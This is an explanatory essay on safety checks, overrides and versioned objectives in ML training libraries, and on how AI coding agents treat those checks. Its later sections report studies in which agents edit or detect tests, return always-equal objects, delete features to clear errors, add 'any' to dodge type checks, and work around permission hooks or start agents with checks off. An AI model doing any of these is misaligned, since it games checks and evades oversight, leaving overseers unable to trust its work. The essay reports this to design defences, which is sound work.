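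The researchers reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size caught two, and a tool that checks array shapes caught one. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs, three of which developers fixed. It did not detect that a trainer had miscounted the steps and stopped too early, or that a function had saved some of the model's weights incorrectly. The checks usually slow training by less than 2%, but learning the rules can take up to 38 hours.

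On 63 programs with no known bugs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate stayed below 2% when it had learned its rules from five or six programs, and below 5% with two or three. If these percentages apply to each rule separately, a healthy run with 100 rules could still raise one or two false alarms. In one faulty run, the tool reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real. Many of the others flagged the absence of a component that only the example program used. Jiang and colleagues found these easy to dismiss, since real violations tend to cluster around one cause.

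TrainCheck learns its rules from examples, so if all of them use offloading with the faulty version of DeepSpeed, it will learn the faulty behaviour as normal. It also stores tensors as short codes that show whether two are equal but not which is larger, so it cannot learn that a better answer should get a higher reward. A run with a reversed reward calls the same functions in the same order as a correct one and would probably break no rule. Developers can add their own kinds of rule, but a directional test is a simpler way to check the reward's sign.

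### Monitors that read the training curves

Another approach is to compare a run's training curves with those of normal runs. The monitor in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward, KL divergence, reply length and similar measurements. The researchers inserted 16 types of fault into reinforcement learning on simple arithmetic problems, including a reward that collapses to zero, a model that repeats itself, and episodes that end too early. The monitor flagged 79% of the runs with obvious faults and 59% of those with subtle ones. Faults in how the trainer assigns credit to individual steps were the hardest to see in the curves.

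The study provides little evidence about false alarms, because only 11 of its 779 runs were normal. Its precision figures imply one false alarm among those 11, which is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 40%. The study's main measure, the F1 score, combines precision with the share of faults found. The score reached 88% for obvious faults, but a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored about 98% on the same runs.

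None of the 16 faults is a reversed reward. A monitor of this type may well miss that fault, since a reversed reward can produce a normal reward curve. The monitor is useful for detecting runs that have gone visibly wrong while nobody is watching.

Zhang and colleagues also tested automatic repair. Once their system had identified the type of fault, a language model chose new training settings and the system ran the training again. This reduced the monitor's own measure of abnormality in 46% of cases, but the typical case got about 6% worse, and the typical case with a reward fault got 63% worse. Even if automatic repair becomes more reliable, it is risky for a safety objective, because a program allowed to adjust the reward or the KL penalty to make the curves look healthy can change what the model is trained to do. A person should therefore decide whether to make such changes.

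### When to halt and when to warn

A library should halt a run when a result proves there is a bug, whatever the user intended, and warn when a healthy run could produce the same result. Of the KL estimators described earlier, K3 can never be negative, so a value clearly below zero means the code is wrong. K1 is often negative for single tokens, and its average over a small batch can fall below zero by chance, so a negative average should trigger a warning, and engineers should investigate if it persists.

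The torchtest2 library labels each finding as a failure or a warning. If the optimiser is missing some of the parameters it should train, the check fails. If a parameter's gradient is exactly zero at the start, the library usually issues only a warning, because many designers set layers to zero on purpose.

This line is hard to draw correctly without trying the checks on real programs. The first version of torchtest2 passed its own tests but reported failures on 21 of 103 healthy models. After Gwardys corrected it, four failures remained. One was the bug in GCViT, two were deliberate design choices and one was a false alarm. A new check should therefore start as a warning, and maintainers should let it halt runs only after it has reported no failures on many healthy runs.

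How strict a check should be also depends on how much time its mistakes waste. Before the first step, a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, so checks can be strict. During a large run, it may leave hundreds of GPUs idle until somebody wakes up. Even so, halting is often worthwhile. If an unnecessary halt wastes 8 hours and an unnoticed fault wastes 10 days, halting saves time on average as long as more than about 3% of alarms are real. However, engineers will probably switch the check off after a few unnecessary halts, which this estimate doesn't account for. A trainer can reduce the lost time by saving the model before it stops, so that an engineer can resume the run with one command.

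| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A clearly bad output scores at least as high as a good one | Halt |
| Splitting the batch changes the gradient by more than rounding | Halt before the first step |
| Copies of the same weights differ between GPUs | Save the model and halt |
| Several related TrainCheck rules fail together | Save the model and halt |
| A single TrainCheck rule fails | Warn |
| Reward, KL divergence or reply length leaves its usual range | Warn |

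The first row applies to a grader that should rank every pair correctly. With a learned reward model, the run should halt only if the model ranks half the pairs or fewer correctly.

Someone also has to see a warning in time to act on it. OpenAI's researchers were asleep while their GPT-2 model learned to write the worst possible text, so they would not have seen a warning in a log file until they woke up. For unattended runs, the trainer should send serious warnings to a person's phone and pause training if nobody responds within a set time.

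## Overrides, changing configurations and code written by AI

A check that can halt a run will sometimes halt one that the user has good reason to continue. If the library has no override, the user can still get past the check by editing the library, switching to another one, or deleting whatever triggers the error. An override is easier, and its design determines how much protection remains after it is used and whether anyone can see what happened.

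### Ways past a safeguard

The compiler for the Rust programming language rules out most memory errors. A programmer who needs a forbidden operation, such as reading from an arbitrary memory address, can put it in a block marked `unsafe`, where most of the compiler's other checks still apply. React, a library for building web pages, escapes text automatically, and developers who want to insert raw HTML have to use the property `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. Some models on Hugging Face's website come with their own Python code, which the company's Transformers library runs only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

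PyTorch's `torch.load` function traditionally read saved models with pickle, a Python format that can run any code hidden in the file. Setting `weights_only=True` guards against this by accepting only plain arrays of numbers and a short list of approved components. A user can switch this safeguard off completely or approve one more component by name.

| Override | What it permits | How far it reaches |
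|---|---|---|
| `unsafe` in Rust | A few forbidden memory operations | One block of code |
| `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` | Raw HTML | One element of a page |
| `trust_remote_code=True` | Code published with a model | All of that code, including later changes unless the user pins a revision |
| `weights_only=False` | Any code in a saved file | One call to `torch.load` |
| `safe_globals([MyTensor])` | One named component in a saved file | One block of code |

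React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` has the clearest name, because a reviewer who has never seen the property will still stop at "dangerously". PyTorch's `weights_only=False` gives no hint of danger, and a newcomer could take it to mean "load everything". `safe_globals` is the narrowest of PyTorch's options. In an example from the documentation, it approves one class for one block of code, and the list of approved classes is empty again afterwards.

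### How PyTorch changed its default

For years `weights_only` was off by default. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki announced that it would be on by default from version 2.6, after warnings since version 2.4. The post cites an intern at ByteDance who attacked large training runs, partly by hiding code in saved models. Anyone who can run code inside a training process can also change its reward, so this safeguard protects the training objective as well as the computer.

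The maintainers knew the change would break programs. Files that contain only ordinary arrays still load, but files that contain a whole model object now fail. Some other types of data need the user's approval, and the error message includes instructions for giving it. A separate tool, TorchFix, finds calls that don't specify the setting.

Users responded to the change in opposite ways. It broke torchsnapshot, a library that saves the state of training runs. A volunteer who packages torchsnapshot for the Nix software collection added a patch, *python3Packages.torchsnapshot*, that sets `weights_only=False` in the failing call. This restored the old risk for everyone who installs that package, although a comment in the patch explains why it is there. According to *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints (#28097)*, two scripts in Microsoft's ONNX Runtime now request the safe mode explicitly,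 which also protects users of older PyTorch versions where it is off by default.

Two cases are too few to show which response is more common. But the packager used PyTorch's own override, so anyone can find the exception by searching for `weights_only=False`. Before version 2.6, a call that omitted this setting carried the same risk.

### What an override should leave behind

A good override should cover as little as possible, have a name that states the risk, and record why somebody used it. Rust programmers often explain the reason in a comment above each `unsafe` block, and an optional tool can require this comment. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes AI agents that add types to old JavaScript programs and follow a similar rule. When an agent cannot resolve a type error without changing what the program does, it suppresses the error with a comment that either marks a real bug for a person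 to review or explains why the code is valid.

The compiler reports an error if the comment they use, `@ts-expect-error`, no longer has an error to suppress. This prevents an outdated override from staying in the code, where it could hide a new fault of the same kind.

A training library could combine these features. Here `failed` maps the name of each failed check to a sentence describing what it found:

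```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Override:
    check: str
    reason: str
    approved_by: str

def apply_overrides(failed, overrides, model_card):
    accepted = {o.check: o for o in overrides
                if o.reason and o.approved_by}
    blocked = set(failed) - set(accepted)
    unneeded = set(accepted) - set(failed)
    if blocked or unneeded:
        raise ValueError(f"blocked: {blocked}; unneeded: {unneeded}")
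    for name, finding in failed.items():
        o = accepted[name]
        model_card.append(f"{finding} {o.reason} ({o.approved_by})")
```

An override that lacks a reason or an approver has no effect, so the run stays blocked. The last lines copy each exception into the model card, the document that developers publish with a model. Someone who downloads the model can then see, for example, that its developers trained it on episodes of varying length, and why. The imitation library's `allow_variable_horizon` setting leaves this disclosure to the researcher.

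The rule about unneeded overrides works only for checks that finish before training starts. The horizon check can trigger late, so a library could not report that override as unneeded on the first step.

### When the same setting changes meaning

Calling `torch.load` with no settings does different things in PyTorch 2.5 and 2.6, which users notice because some files no longer load. When Hugging Face switched off TRL's default KL penalty, a script that left β unset kept running but trained towards a different objective.

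Most configuration files contain only the settings that somebody changed, so a colleague who copies one to a newer version of the library also gets the newer defaults. To prevent this, the trainer should save every value it used, including defaults, along with the library's version.

Even a value that someone copies exactly can change its meaning. Matrenok and colleagues compared four training methods in one trainer, and each method has a parameter called β. These are the ranges they tried:

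| Method | β for general chat | β for programming |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SimPO | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| REBEL | 0.000001 to 0.01 | 0.0001 to 1 |
| QRPO | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.003 to 0.03 |

For programming, they wanted to keep the model closer to its starting point, so they made β ten times larger in QRPO, their own method. In REBEL they made it a hundred times larger, because the differences between rewards were about ten times bigger too. QRPO did not need that extra adjustment because it replaces each reward with a rank, the share of the reference model's replies that score no higher. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranks unchanged. A saved β is therefore of little use unless the method and reward scale are saved with it.

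A library could address this with versioned objectives. A saved run would contain a record like this one, in an invented format:

```yaml
objective: grpo_token_penalty, version 2
kl_strength: 0.04
reward: refusal_grader, version 5, from 0 to 1, higher is better
library: 0.14.0
```

Version 2 would stand for one exact formula, including the KL estimator, its placement and the rule for averaging over tokens. The maintainers could add a version 3 but never alter version 2. If they found a bug in version 2, they would mark it as faulty and have the library warn anyone who used it. Researchers could still reproduce old results, and nobody's objective would change during a routine upgrade.

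Pinning the whole library is simpler, but it preserves every bug. A team that had pinned Transformers in September 2024 would still have the error that gave short refusals too much weight. Security fixes are another reason to upgrade. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes a flaw in the `weights_only` mode that could let a malicious file corrupt memory and perhaps run code. A team should be able to install such a fix without changing what its model learns, so the objective needs its own version number.

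When an objective changes, users need to know whether the change affects them. PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0* release notes are a good model. By default, PyTorch used to print only a warning before running code downloaded from other people's repositories, and it now asks the user to confirm. The notes list the one value of this option that users must remove from their programs and the three that still work as before.

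Before an upgrade, a training library could also measure the effect by processing a fixed batch of examples with both versions and printing the differences in rewards, loss and gradient. For the earlier batch with one refusal and one long answer, a report on the averaging fix would have read "refusals: 50% of weight before, 1% after". A safety team would understand that line much more easily than a note about gradient accumulation.

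### The case against strict tools

Researchers often need objectives that library designers did not foresee. Matrenok and colleagues built QRPO by modifying TRL's trainers, and its loss function takes only a few lines. A library that accepted only approved objectives would have made their work harder. Rejecting unusual values of β would also cause problems, since SimPO's normal range starts at 2 and some of REBEL's values are 0.000002 or less. The library should therefore refuse only combinations of settings that contradict the user's stated aim, such as a KL penalty that has no effect on average. For a new objective, the library can prompt the researcher for a toy problem with a known answer, which would be useful to them anyway.

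Users can also patch the library to remove a refusal, as the torchsnapshot packager did, or maintain their own copy of it. An open-source project can't prevent this, but it can make overriding a check easier than patching it out, so that most people who disagree with a check leave a searchable record and keep the other checks.

The risk of false confidence is harder to dismiss. A user who trusts `weights_only=True` may open files from strangers that they would otherwise have avoided, and then be harmed by the flaw that GitLab describes. Someone who sees "all safety checks passed" may likewise stop reading the model's outputs. The message should report what the library did and did not test, for instance "20 of 20 pairs ranked correctly; KL penalty not tested". Removing the checks would not solve the problem, because engineers already draw unwarranted confidence from a rising reward curve.

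Every check is also more code that can be wrong, so checks could add to the bugs that Matrenok and colleagues found in the most widely used libraries. But much of the trouble comes from options that users can combine freely. Two KL estimators, two placements, three ways to average over tokens and an optional division by the standard deviation make 24 objectives, and few maintainers will test them all. If a library offers six named objectives instead, its maintainers can test every one on the toy refusal task after each change. This makes the library less flexible, but that is probably a good trade-off for most users.

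### AI agents as users of the library

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so an agent often calls the training library, reads its errors and decides how to respond. Redwood Research argues that this makes mistakes like Anthropic's accidental grading of reasoning more likely. It says current AIs mainly try to do well on whatever training might check, so they seem likely to miss a fault that no check covers. People will also have less time to look at each piece of work, and some AIs might try to undermine safety measures.

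*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) supports the first part of this argument. Wynter planted defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects and asked three Claude models to review and repair them, five times each. When the defect was visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name, the models fixed it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. When the defect broke a rule about how the project fits together, they fixed it in only 5 to 19 of 45. A rule like "graders must not see the reasoning" is usually of this second kind, because code that breaks it looks normal.

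An external checker that gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair raised the share of runs with a working repair from 45% to 93% for Claude Fable 5.1, the largest model. The mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 reached 90% with the checker, at about a fifth of what Fable cost without it. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the agents could not compile or test their code, which made working without the checker harder than usual. Even so, the result suggests that precise error messages help agents more than a better model does.

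Working alone, Fable got rid of the defect in 44 of 125 runs by removing the new feature. With the checker, it never removed the feature, but only because the checker also reported deleted files. When the checker did not report deleted files, Fable removed the feature in 17 runs and Sonnet in 29.

An agent can take the same shortcut when a training library refuses to run. If the library stops because the K3 estimator is in the reward, the agent can clear the error by moving the estimator or by deleting the KL penalty. The error message should therefore state that the penalty must stay, and the library should compare the objective before and after the repair, which it can do if the objective is versioned.

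### Whether agents respect tests and types

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat to pass a test. They altered the tests of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, told the models to follow the instructions, and counted every pass as cheating. On one set of realistic tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. Some models edited the tests, even though the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected the test or returned an object that compares as equal to anything.

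That last trick would also defeat the directional test described earlier, which checks whether `r_good > r_bad`. A reward object can define its own `>` that always returns true. The check should convert both rewards to plain numbers before comparing them and run in a process that the agent cannot modify.

These models are more than a year old. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found reward hacking in 1.9% of GPT-5.1's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro and in 68% of those by the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The tests did not give all models the same access to the internet or to each project's history, so part of the difference may come from how much opportunity each model had to cheat.

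Agents also weaken type checks. Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, examined proposed changes to projects in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Agents added the type `any`, which switches off checking for a value, 2.16 times per change on average, compared with 0.24 for people. One agent, GitHub Copilot, removed more uses of `any` than it added. The data go up to 2025. An agent working with separate Reward and Loss types could similarly bypass type checks by reading the plain number inside them.

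Lee and colleagues also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' changes and rejected 42.6%. For human changes, the figures were 25.3% and 2.6%, so most apparently had no decision yet. The agents' higher acceptance rate therefore does not show that reviewers prefer their code. Among changes with a decision, projects accepted about 52% of those from agents and 91% of those from people.

An agent's report that its tests pass is weak evidence that its code works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software in stages, and only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed hidden tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests run only 27% of the Python lines that agents change. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' changes to tests add mocks, which are stand-ins that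 return a preset answer, compared with 26% for other contributors. A test with a mocked grader would pass even if the real grader were reversed.

Ferdous (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, found that AI agents break compatibility with existing programs less often than people do. They did so in 3.45% of changes overall, but in 6.72% when they refactored code, the kind of work that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 sign error. In one test case from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused repeated requests to approve a change while checks on a food label were failing, because the label left out an allergen.

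### Overrides that an agent cannot grant itself

Written instructions help, but not reliably. The strictest wording that Zhong and colleagues tried cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of short problems from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated a third of the time. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a page of rules. Three scored about the same as before, but Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99% to 68% because it followed a general rule that clashed with the tasks.

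Dhuri also placed a gate in front of a mock service to block forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate stopped them all. These numbers are small, and because of a mistake in the script, the study could not show for most of these boundaries how agents with the rules would have behaved without the gate. A gate has the advantage of working whether or not the agent has understood the rules.

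Companies can build such gates with existing products. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists coding agents with hooks, small programs that run at set moments and can block an action or keep the agent from finishing until tests pass. However, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which the model, while trying to finish the user's task, worked around broken permission hooks or started other agents with permission checks off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, a company could still see up to 100 cases per million completions.

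An agent that can edit both the training code and the checks on it can make any check pass. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined proposals in which agents changed both a program and the automated system that builds and tests it. Projects merged between 43% and 56% of these proposals without human inspection. The data manifest, the pairs for the directional test and the list of overrides should therefore be in files that agents can read but not change.

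The `approved_by` field in the earlier sketch needs the same protection, because an agent could fill in a name. A written reason is not a safeguard by itself, because language models can easily produce plausible ones. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates* cites the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, which labeled malicious changes as "isolated diagnostics", among other things. A person has to approve the override through a system that the agent cannot operate.

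This will be tolerable only if such requests are rare, so the library should also give the agent an acceptable way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate of cheating on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An error message from a training library could similarly let the agent either repair the objective without removing any of its terms or stop and request an override.
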